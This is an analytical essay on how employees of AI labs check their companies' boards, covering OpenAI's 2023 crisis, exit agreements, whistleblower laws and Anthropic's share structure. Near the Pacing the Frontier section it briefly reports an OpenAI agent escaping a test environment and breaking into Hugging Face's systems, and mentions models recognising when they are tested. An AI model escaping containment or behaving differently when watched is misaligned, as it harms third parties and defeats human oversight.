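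In July, warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, and office staff and store managers joined the protests. The shelves emptied, customers stayed away, and sales fell by more than 90 per cent. The board fired several organisers, which made the protests grow. After about six weeks, Arthur T. agreed to buy the other side's shares for more than $1.5 billion, and everyone went back to work.

The workers had a profit-sharing retirement plan, bonuses and better pay than many supermarkets offered. They credited Arthur T. with these benefits and feared that new managers would cut them or sell the chain. So a workforce can side with a chief executive for financial reasons without holding equity, and a company that paid its staff only in cash could face a similar revolt. The workers also risked more than OpenAI's staff did, because they gave up wages for weeks without any promise of a job elsewhere.

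The same chief executive received much less help in 2025. The board put him on leave in May, accusing him of resisting its oversight and of planning a work stoppage, and dismissed him in September. There were protests but no general walkout, and the stores stayed open and stocked.

Several things had changed. His three sisters, who together held a majority of the shares, supported the board, so the workers could not hope for another sale to him. When the board suspended Arthur T., it also suspended managers loyal to him, which removed some of the people most likely to lead a walkout. It also promised to keep the bonuses, profit sharing and low prices. No one can say which of these mattered most, and some employees may simply have been tired of the family's quarrels.

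OpenAI's directors did the reverse on nearly every point. They gave control of the company to an executive who wanted Altman to return, and offered employees no assurance about the tender offer. Market Basket's experience in 2025 suggests that a board can sometimes dismiss a popular chief executive if it protects what workers fear losing. But a supermarket's directors can promise on their own to keep a bonus scheme, whereas OpenAI's would have needed an outside buyer to guarantee the price of a unit.

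### The case for staff as a check on the board

The staff's power can be a safeguard as well as a problem for the mission. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, and almost nobody could sue them. If they made a serious mistake, the staff were the only people inside the company who could force them to correct it. Sutskever, who had voted with the board's majority, later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Employees know the business well, and those with equity have a strong reason to pay attention when the board puts it at risk.

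The number of staff who agreed may also be a reason to trust their judgement. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, if each member judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 747 employees had a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be almost certain to be right. But if 742 of them copied the majority of the first five, the group would be right only 68 per cent of the time. OpenAI's staff could see one another's signatures and had heard mainly from the executives, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 747 independent judgements would be.

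Most of the staff also lacked the most important evidence. A board exists partly to judge things that employees cannot see, such as whether the chief executive is telling the directors the truth. Murati and Sutskever knew far more about this, and both had severely criticised Altman in private.

The case for a staff check is stronger when employees can judge the issue for themselves. According to the *New Yorker* article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, some years before Altman's dismissal OpenAI executives discussed a plan to set national governments against one another, so that each would feel it was dangerous not to fund the company. They dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a policy adviser at the time, said that the risk of losing staff had always mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman said he had not been serious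 about the plan. If he was, the employees' threat to leave stopped a plan that might have raised a great deal of money.

In 2026 staff challenged Brockman again, this time over a donation to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns against strict AI regulation. He and his wife had given it $25 million and had planned to give another $25 million. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the committee, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* that OpenAI published a post on 1 June distancing itself from the committee, and that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had previewed the post for staff.

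Staff also warned on the company's internal messaging system that the donations could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ* (2026). Brockman then withdrew the second half of the money. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that he said the committee had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. His explanation fits the staff's account but does not confirm that he withdrew the money because employees might leave.

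These cases count against the idea that employees with equity always defend their leaders. But the donation was Brockman's own money, and cancelling it cost the staff nothing. The cancellation may have protected their equity by making it easier to recruit and keep researchers. Neither case shows what employees would do if the mission required a decision that halved the value of their shares.

### Ways to weaken the incentive

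Altman saw the conflict before OpenAI existed. He wrote to Musk that its researchers should have financial upside "uncorrelated to what they build", which would remove some of the conflict, according to techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*. He suggested a competitive salary and equity in Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran. Researchers could have supported shutting down a dangerous project without losing money.

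But she would have owed her wealth partly to Altman's other company. Something similar did happen to Brockman in 2017, when Altman gave him a stake, then worth $10 million, in the family office that manages Altman's fortune. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, warned that Brockman would have "greater allegiance to Sam" as a result, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman said he wouldn't put it quite like that.

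OpenAI tried capped returns. Once an employee reaches the cap, she has no financial reason to want more growth, but she can still lose money in a collapse. Suppose she received units worth $1 million when the company was valued at $27 billion, with a cap of twice that amount. At a valuation of $86 billion, she has reached the cap, so her units are worth at most $2 million even if the valuation doubles. But if the board's decision sends the valuation back to $27 billion, she could lose half of her holding. The tenfold cap that OpenAI reportedly used in 2023 was too high to have removed the incentive to seek growth by that November. A lower cap would have made it harder to hire people whom competitors were offering uncapped returns.

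Paying staff entirely in cash would remove both effects. But OpenAI would have had to replace roughly $6 billion of stock awards with cash. It was already spending far more than it earned, so it would have needed more money from investors and become more dependent on them. Employees without unvested equity can also carry out a threat to resign more easily, even if they have less reason to make one.

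Employees could instead pledge their equity to charity, as many at Anthropic have done. If an engineer with $10 million of stock has irrevocably given away 80 per cent of it, a fall of half in the share price costs her $1 million instead of $5 million, and the charity loses the other $4 million. But if she believes the charity will save lives with the money, she may resist the board's decision just as strongly as before and feel more justified in doing so.

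## How staff speak out or leave one at a time

In November 2023, hundreds of OpenAI employees feared for their equity at the same time, which made it easier for them to act together. An employee who criticises the company on her own risks her equity, and the company can usually replace her. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI also risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise it.

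### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release giving up legal claims against the company. The release included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a former employer. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reposted on his blog, Piper wrote that the promise lasted for life and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed broke it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised OpenAI, could lose all their vested equity.

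Companies often offer severance pay in return for such a promise, and a leaver who refuses gives up only that extra money. At OpenAI, a leaver who refused risked losing pay she had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called this "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

A few days later Piper published leaked documents showing that the threat also appeared in the papers governing employees' equity. Departing employees had 60 days to sign the release or lose their vested units. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, which would leave them owning units they had no way to sell.

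Altman apologised on X. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that OpenAI had never taken any back, and that he had not known about the provision. The leaked documents made it harder to believe that he had not known. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023, and Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. His signature made him responsible for the terms, but it does not prove that he knew about them, because a chief executive can sign a long legal document without reading every clause.

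Even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, the threat could keep people quiet. Suppose an engineer has $2 million of vested units and thinks there is a one in ten chance that OpenAI will cancel them if she refuses to sign. Refusing would cost her $200,000 on average. She also can't ask former colleagues how they handled the decision if their agreements forbid them to discuss it.

The incorporation papers were already seven months old when 747 employees signed the staff letter, so a mass move to Microsoft could have put their vested units at risk too. But if nearly everyone had left, the units would have lost most of their value anyway, and OpenAI would have badly needed to get people back. A threat to cancel equity is therefore much more effective against one critic than against a whole workforce.

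### What Daniel Kokotajlo risked

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the exit papers, which put his equity at risk. Time magazine puts that equity at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo wrote in an online discussion that it was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He was still not completely free to speak, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

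OpenAI gave in within days of Piper's first report. It told former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo kept his $2 million in equity, though he had no reason to expect that when he refused to sign.

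*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, by Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), attributes OpenAI's retreat to media coverage. The timing supports this, but Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier. OpenAI might therefore have changed its standard papers without the publicity, but it seems less likely that it would have released hundreds of former employees so quickly.

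Kokotajlo was one of many safety researchers who left that year. In August he estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left in the past several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought they had given up individually, without coordinating. The departures weakened OpenAI's safety work, but the people leaving had no common demand that the board could have met to keep them.

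### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also asked some departing employees not to criticise it. In July 2024, after questions on an online forum, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that its severance agreements had routinely included non-disparagement clauses, as had some of its employment contracts outside the United States. Some agreements left it unclear whether people could disclose that they had signed such a clause. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the clauses since 1 June. He said that anyone who had already signed one could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

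McCandlish also said that Anthropic had never tied such an agreement to vested equity. If that is right, its employees faced much less pressure than those at OpenAI. Someone who turns down $50,000 in severance to keep her freedom to speak also keeps all her vested equity, but she may need the money while she looks for a job. Former employees who had signed still had to guess whether Anthropic's promise about safety concerns covered, say, a complaint about the chief executive's honesty.

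### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They thought AI could bring great benefits but also posed risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. They argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that confidentiality agreements kept the people who knew most about the dangers from speaking out. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

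They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to report concerns about risks to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff discuss these concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
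4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, even though OpenAI had dropped its threat to vested equity two weeks earlier. They may have feared for their jobs, their unvested equity or their relationships with colleagues. In November 2023, by contrast, OpenAI employees were safer with their names on the list alongside everyone else's.

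The signatories did not threaten to resign, and a threat from four anonymous employees would have had little force. OpenAI had already met part of the first request before the letter appeared. The fourth request was the hardest for any company to accept, because the company would have had to let employees decide when the other channels had failed.

### The securities complaint and the court brief

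In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

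An SEC rule forbids obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule without silencing anyone. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality statement, although the agency knew of no employee the wording had stopped from reporting. So OpenAI could not have answered the complaint about its agreements just by saying that it had never used them against anyone. But the rule protects only reports about securities violations, such as misleading investors, and an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may have no such violation to report.

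In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit. Represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, they opposed OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. They argued that this would violate OpenAI's mission, and that OpenAI had used its structure to recruit staff, who had believed its assurances that the nonprofit would put safety and public benefit before profit. Unlike Musk's lawyers, they could describe those assurances first-hand.

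The twelve had already left, so they could not threaten to resign. Any who still owned units were also arguing against a restructuring that might have made those units more valuable. If OpenAI had not released them the year before, any who had signed the old exit papers could have broken a lifelong promise by joining the brief.

On 5 May 2025, less than a month after the former employees filed their brief, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, so their views probably mattered more to OpenAI than the brief did. The former employees may have helped persuade them, but nothing public shows how much.

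### California's whistleblower rules

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract or a threat to stop them from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to act. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company.

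An employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a "catastrophic" risk, or that the company has broken SB 53, for example by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues explain that a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage.

Suppose a safety tester finds that a model gives useful help with a weapon that could kill 200 people. SB 53 protects her if she tells the attorney general. If she thinks the model might contribute to 30 deaths, SB 53 protects her only if the company has also broken the law. It doesn't cover a software engineer who reads the same test results but does not work on risk, although other laws may protect him if he reports a violation.

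| What the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism over risks | No contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports |
| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and outside experts | An anonymous internal channel at large developers |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public | Nothing |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | Nothing |

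The law therefore helps an employee who wants to tell an official, but not one who wants to warn the public. Even an employee with legal protection may struggle to prove that her employer punished her for speaking. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. Employees who watch such a dispute can't tell who is right, and may decide it is safer to say nothing.

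### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a broader bill on 15 May 2025, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It had co-sponsors from both parties. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The tester who feared 30 deaths could rely on that protection. The bill would also stop companies from making employees agree in advance to take disputes to private arbitration, which keeps them out of public view.

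Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and would give them six years to bring a claim. The bill offers no reward for reporting. A researcher who loses $2 million of unvested equity by speaking out would therefore have to prove retaliation and hope that a court awarded compensation for the loss.

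Twenty-two outside groups have endorsed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which names restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the problem the bill is meant to solve. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500 reported that Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November.

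The defence bill was also unfinished in mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. If neither bill becomes law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections. Democrats will then control both chambers by wide margins, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The change of control need not hurt the chances of Grassley's bill, since it already has Democratic co-sponsors.

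The Great American AI Act, a separate House draft from June 2026, could weaken California's law. It includes whistleblower protections but would also override some state rules on how companies build AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that California's frontier safety law would be "federalized", according to the office of a lawmaker who co-wrote the draft. Whether employees gained or lost protection would depend on the final federal law's whistleblower provisions.

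### Two letters that carried no threat to quit

In an open letter in February 2026, several hundred Google employees and several dozen from OpenAI asked their companies' leaders to stand with Anthropic and refuse the demands the Defense Department was making of it. The department was pressing Anthropic to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight, and Anthropic had refused.

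This was a coordination problem between companies. If Anthropic refused and OpenAI accepted, the department could change supplier, and Anthropic would lose the business without preventing the uses it objected to. The signatories wanted leaders at both companies to know they had support for refusing. But they did not say they would resign if their leaders ignored them, and the OpenAI signatories were a small fraction of the company's several thousand staff.

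OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within about a day of the letter's publication. Altman said it contained the same two limits, though critics doubted the wording would enforce them. A few days later OpenAI added clearer language about the surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted the company had rushed. The staff letter may have contributed to the change, but so may public criticism and OpenAI's wish to keep customers. Altman had told employees before the deal that he shared Anthropic's limits, so the letter does not show that staff changed his mind. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the agreement in March.

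The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026. More than 1,100 people had signed it at launch, and the total later reached 1,386. They asked the US government to act to pace the development of the most advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request, so their employees could sign without opposing their employers.

A company has good reason to support a rule that binds every company while refusing to slow down alone. Suppose either of two companies would lose $10 billion if it alone delayed a model by six months, because customers would move to the other, but each would lose only $2 billion if both delayed. Their directors might welcome a government rule and still reject an employee's request to delay alone. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic would do if staff asked them to give up an advantage.

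It is also hard to trace what the letter achieved. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress introduced two bills that month, one for testing advanced models before release and one requiring a way to shut down the most powerful systems. But an OpenAI agent also escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the White House was already in advanced talks with AI companies about voluntary standards by the start of the month. The break-in or the talks could also explain why politicians were paying more attention.

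### Leaving before equity vests

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone this decade, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. The post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He wanted AI companies to coordinate and thought a temporary pause in improving their models might even be necessary.

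Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six months, so Coxon left with none. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). Nobody has published the size of his grant. If it had been worth $4 million, vesting evenly over four years, including the six-month wait, he would have received $500,000 by staying two more months. He would also have given up the other $3.5 million, but earning that would have taken another three and a half years at Anthropic.

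By refusing to promise to keep quiet, Kokotajlo risked losing equity he had already earned. Coxon lost equity because he left early, and would have lost it even if he had said nothing. But giving it up made him more believable, since people who warn about AI are often suspected of advertising how powerful their company's products are.

He still owned equity in OpenAI, but this gives little reason to doubt his sincerity. A warning that damaged only Anthropic might have helped OpenAI and made his equity more valuable, but he criticised both companies and suggested a pause that could have hurt both.

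Coxon's evidence was more limited than his post might suggest. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what it would do as the pressure grew, and about models that increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Someone who has seen test results hidden from regulators can tell an investigator which document to request. Coxon could offer an informed opinion about where the industry was heading, which is useful but harder to check.

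At least one senior colleague agreed with Coxon without resigning. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. By staying, Hubinger kept his access to the models and his chance to influence the work. Readers also had less reason to suspect him of speaking out of resentment than if he had quit, though a company may also gain from looking tolerant of criticism.

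Researchers who have stayed longer usually lose less by leaving, because they can keep their vested equity. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock. But vested equity can still tie researchers to the company. A former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about" vested equity he could not yet sell, because it was a huge proportion of his net worth. He still talked publicly about the financial pressures on AI companies, though criticising OpenAI's safety record might have felt riskier.

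### Compared with November 2023

Coxon's resignation got far more attention than most staff protests, and Congress was discussing AI safety within days. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that alarm about AI had grown after he left. Senate negotiators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask AI companies to prove they were taking reasonable precautions. Reuters did not report that the senators were acting because of Coxon. Leaders of several large AI companies had also called for a slower pace, and Congress had been working on AI bills for months. President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules.

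| Protest | Who could grant the request | What the signatories could withhold | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, November 2023 | OpenAI's board | Nearly the whole workforce | The board reinstated Altman within two days |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | AI companies | Very little, since most had already left | California later required an anonymous channel |
| Military letter, February 2026 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Their work, though they did not threaten to | OpenAI signed its own agreement, then amended it |
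| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government | Nothing the government directly relied on | Congress debated several AI bills |

OpenAI's board could reinstate Altman with one decision, and it would have lost its staff within days if the threat was real. Congress needs majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature to pass a law, and it doesn't lose anything directly when a researcher leaves Anthropic. The later protests would therefore probably have taken longer to produce results even if just as many people had signed.

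The staff's demand in 2023 also protected their equity, and investors wanted the same thing. Most of the later critics asked for changes that would cost companies money or restrict what they could sell. One exception was the demand that OpenAI stop threatening to cancel former employees' equity. Agreeing to this would cost OpenAI almost nothing, since it said it had never cancelled any, and keeping the threat would have made it harder to recruit people who expected to be paid in equity.

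## How Anthropic gives employees shares and votes

Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on a few company matters, which OpenAI's staff did not have in November 2023. The vote comes with a special class of shares that pay nothing, and employees seem to receive these shares mostly for promising other shares to charity. How they would vote depends partly on how much money they have at stake, which became clearer when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

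### What the staff own

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Many employees hold options to buy shares for far less. The average exercise price was $2.89, so someone with 100,000 options at that price could pay $289,000 for shares worth $8.3 million, a gain of about $8 million before tax.

On 30 June, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would have cost to exercise them. Vested options made up $50.1 billion of this, and unvested options made up the other $48.1 billion. These figures come from the registration statement that Anthropic filed on 26 October, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* summarises.

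Anthropic based these sums on its own estimate of the share price on 30 June, which was probably well below $83. A funding round in May had valued the company at $965 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), whereas at $83 a share it was worth roughly $1.5 trillion. The options were therefore probably worth much more by the time of the listing.

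Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Dividing $98.2 billion among them gives $18.5 million each, but this average is a poor estimate of what a typical employee has. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of the staff had been there for less than two years. The low average exercise price suggests that people who joined early, when the shares were cheap, hold most of the value, and some of them may have left.

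Anthropic also pays staff in restricted stock units, which have no exercise price. It had $23.7 billion of expense from these units left to record, over an average of about two years.

### When they can sell

Like OpenAI, Anthropic let employees sell some equity before it listed. In 2025 it offered to buy shares from current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Each could sell up to 20 per cent of their holding, to a maximum of $2 million, so someone with $20 million of shares could sell only a tenth of them.

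A much larger tender offer followed in April 2026. Shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for $4.66 billion in total. Anyone who sold 10,000 shares received about $259,000, but seven months later those shares were worth $830,000 at the listing price.

The seven co-founders were the only existing shareholders to sell in the public offering, but many other employees could sell on the market from the first trading day. IBTimes UK reports that eligible staff could transfer up to 10 per cent of the shares and other securities covered by the restrictions from then, and another 35 per cent once Anthropic published its results for 2026. The terms vary between holders.

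Under these rules, an engineer with 100,000 shares could sell 10,000 on the first day and 35,000 after the results, but would have to wait longer to sell the other 55,000. This is more generous than the usual six-month lock-up. However, if a boardroom dispute in January 2027 cut the share price from $90 to $45, she would lose about $4 million on the 90,000 shares she could not yet sell.

### Pledging shares to charity

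Anthropic has encouraged employees to donate part of their equity by matching their donations. In its early job advertisements, it offered a three-to-one match on up to half of an employee's equity grant. In later advertisements, it offered a one-to-one match on up to a quarter.

| Terms | Most that an employee with a $10 million grant could have matched | Anthropic's contribution | Total for charity |
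|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $5 million | $15 million | $20 million |
| Later | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |

The early terms would have been very expensive for a company with thousands of staff. They also gave early employees a much stronger reason to pledge, because charities received four dollars for every dollar an employee gave. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to matching them.

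The seven co-founders have each pledged 80 per cent of their equity. Each held about 240 million shares before the listing, worth about $20 billion at $83 a share, so a founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion. However, Anthropic told investors that the pledges were voluntary, revocable and not legally binding.

People can give away shares without giving up all the votes attached to them. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend which causes receive the money. The shares were worth about $384 million at the listing price but carry only a tiny part of the shareholder vote.

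Anthropic has also placed 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, in its own Public Benefit Fund. The shares are non-voting, so they give the fund's managers no influence over Anthropic.

### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of shares. The public can buy only one of them, and three carry no economic rights (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

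| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | Yes | One vote per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few specified matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | No | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
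| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is run by trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval, so the trust cannot fill a majority of the board on its own.

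The Class F share lets the founders choose the three directors elected by the general vote. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can control it (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the Class A holders' vote (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

Employees who own Class A shares can vote in these elections, but all Class A holders together have only 49.9 per cent of the general vote. The founders have the other 50.1 per cent, so they win whenever they agree. Because these two groups hold the whole general vote, Class E gives employees a different kind of vote.

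### What Class E shares do

Anthropic gives Class E shares only to employees other than its seven co-founders. Employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, a blogger who read the filing closely. An engineer who has pledged 200,000 shares has about ten times as many Class E votes as one who has pledged 20,000. A colleague who has pledged nothing has few or none, however many Class A shares she owns.

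The votes cover only a small range of decisions. Popular AI calls them votes on "specified protections", while IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* refers to "a narrow set of issues". In September, before the filing was public, The Information reported that employees would have "tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues", in Business Standard's summary. Neither IBTimes Australia nor Business Standard lists the issues or gives the majority employees would need.

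With a tie-breaking vote, employees would decide the outcome when two other groups disagreed. If their vote instead protected part of the company's rules, the founders might need the employees' consent to change that part, but the employees could not force a change themselves.

The most important claim about Class E is thezvi's reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This reading is consistent with either kind of vote. It also resembles a safeguard Anthropic described when it announced the trust in 2023, under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. If the new reading is right, employees who have pledged shares now have a say in whether that happens. That would not necessarily let them undo a particular decision by the directors, such as dismissing the chief executive.

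Class E shares last only as long as the Class F share. If fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, according to IBTimes Australia. When it ends, Anthropic redeems both classes without payment. Employees would therefore lose their special votes about a year and a half after the fifth founder left. The trust would keep its share, which has no expiry date.

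### If the board dismissed the chief executive

In November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether Anthropic could have the same crisis as OpenAI. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. But Anthropic's directors can still dismiss a chief executive, and employees can threaten to leave.

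Suppose that in January 2027 the four directors the trust elected conclude that Amodei has misled them about safety tests. They dismiss him by four votes to three, and most of the staff object. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees could not have dismissed him themselves, because the trust has power over who sits on the board but no direct power over the chief executive.

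Without the founders' support, employees could do very little by voting. Shareholders do not normally vote on a chief executive's dismissal, so employees' Class A shares would not help. Employees could support new candidates for the three board seats that shareholders elect, but the founders control those seats, and three directors cannot outvote the four who voted for the dismissal. Only the trust can remove those four. Class E votes would help only if the dispute involved one of the few matters they cover.

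**Voting with the founders.** Amodei would need three other founders to vote with him to control the Class F share. He would probably get those votes, since his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is one of the seven founders, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes the group as close-knit and still united five years after founding the company. But if his dismissal also meant losing his vote in the founders' company, the remaining six founders could split evenly. The Class F share would then generally follow the Class A vote, which would give public investors much more influence than they normally have.

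Even if Anthropic's founders were united, they could not simply vote a dismissed chief executive back in. In 2015 a Delaware court ruled in *Gorman v. Salamone* that a majority shareholder could not change a company's bylaws to let shareholders dismiss and replace its chief executive, because the change interfered with the board's authority to run the company. Anthropic is also a Delaware corporation, so its founders would face the same obstacle.

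They could instead ask employees to help them overrule the trust. If they succeeded, they might be able to replace the four directors, whom the trust could no longer keep in office. But this could be slow, because under Delaware law a company's board must normally approve a change to its charter before shareholders vote on it. The four directors could refuse, unless the charter already lets the founders and employees act without the board.

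A listed company also has to give its shareholders notice of a vote, which would take weeks, whereas OpenAI's staff got Altman back in five days.

The quickest way for employees to reverse the dismissal would be to persuade the trust to replace one or more of the directors it appoints. If the board had voted four to three, one new director could reverse the result. OpenAI's staff had no similar body to appeal to in 2023, because OpenAI's directors chose their own successors.

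The trustees own no Anthropic shares, so they would not lose money if the share price fell. Zinner reports that one of the five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic issued the final prospectus. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees as Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. None of them runs AI research, so they might rely heavily on employees and directors to explain the test results. If they still agreed with the directors, nothing in the published descriptions of the trust would require them to defer to the employees.

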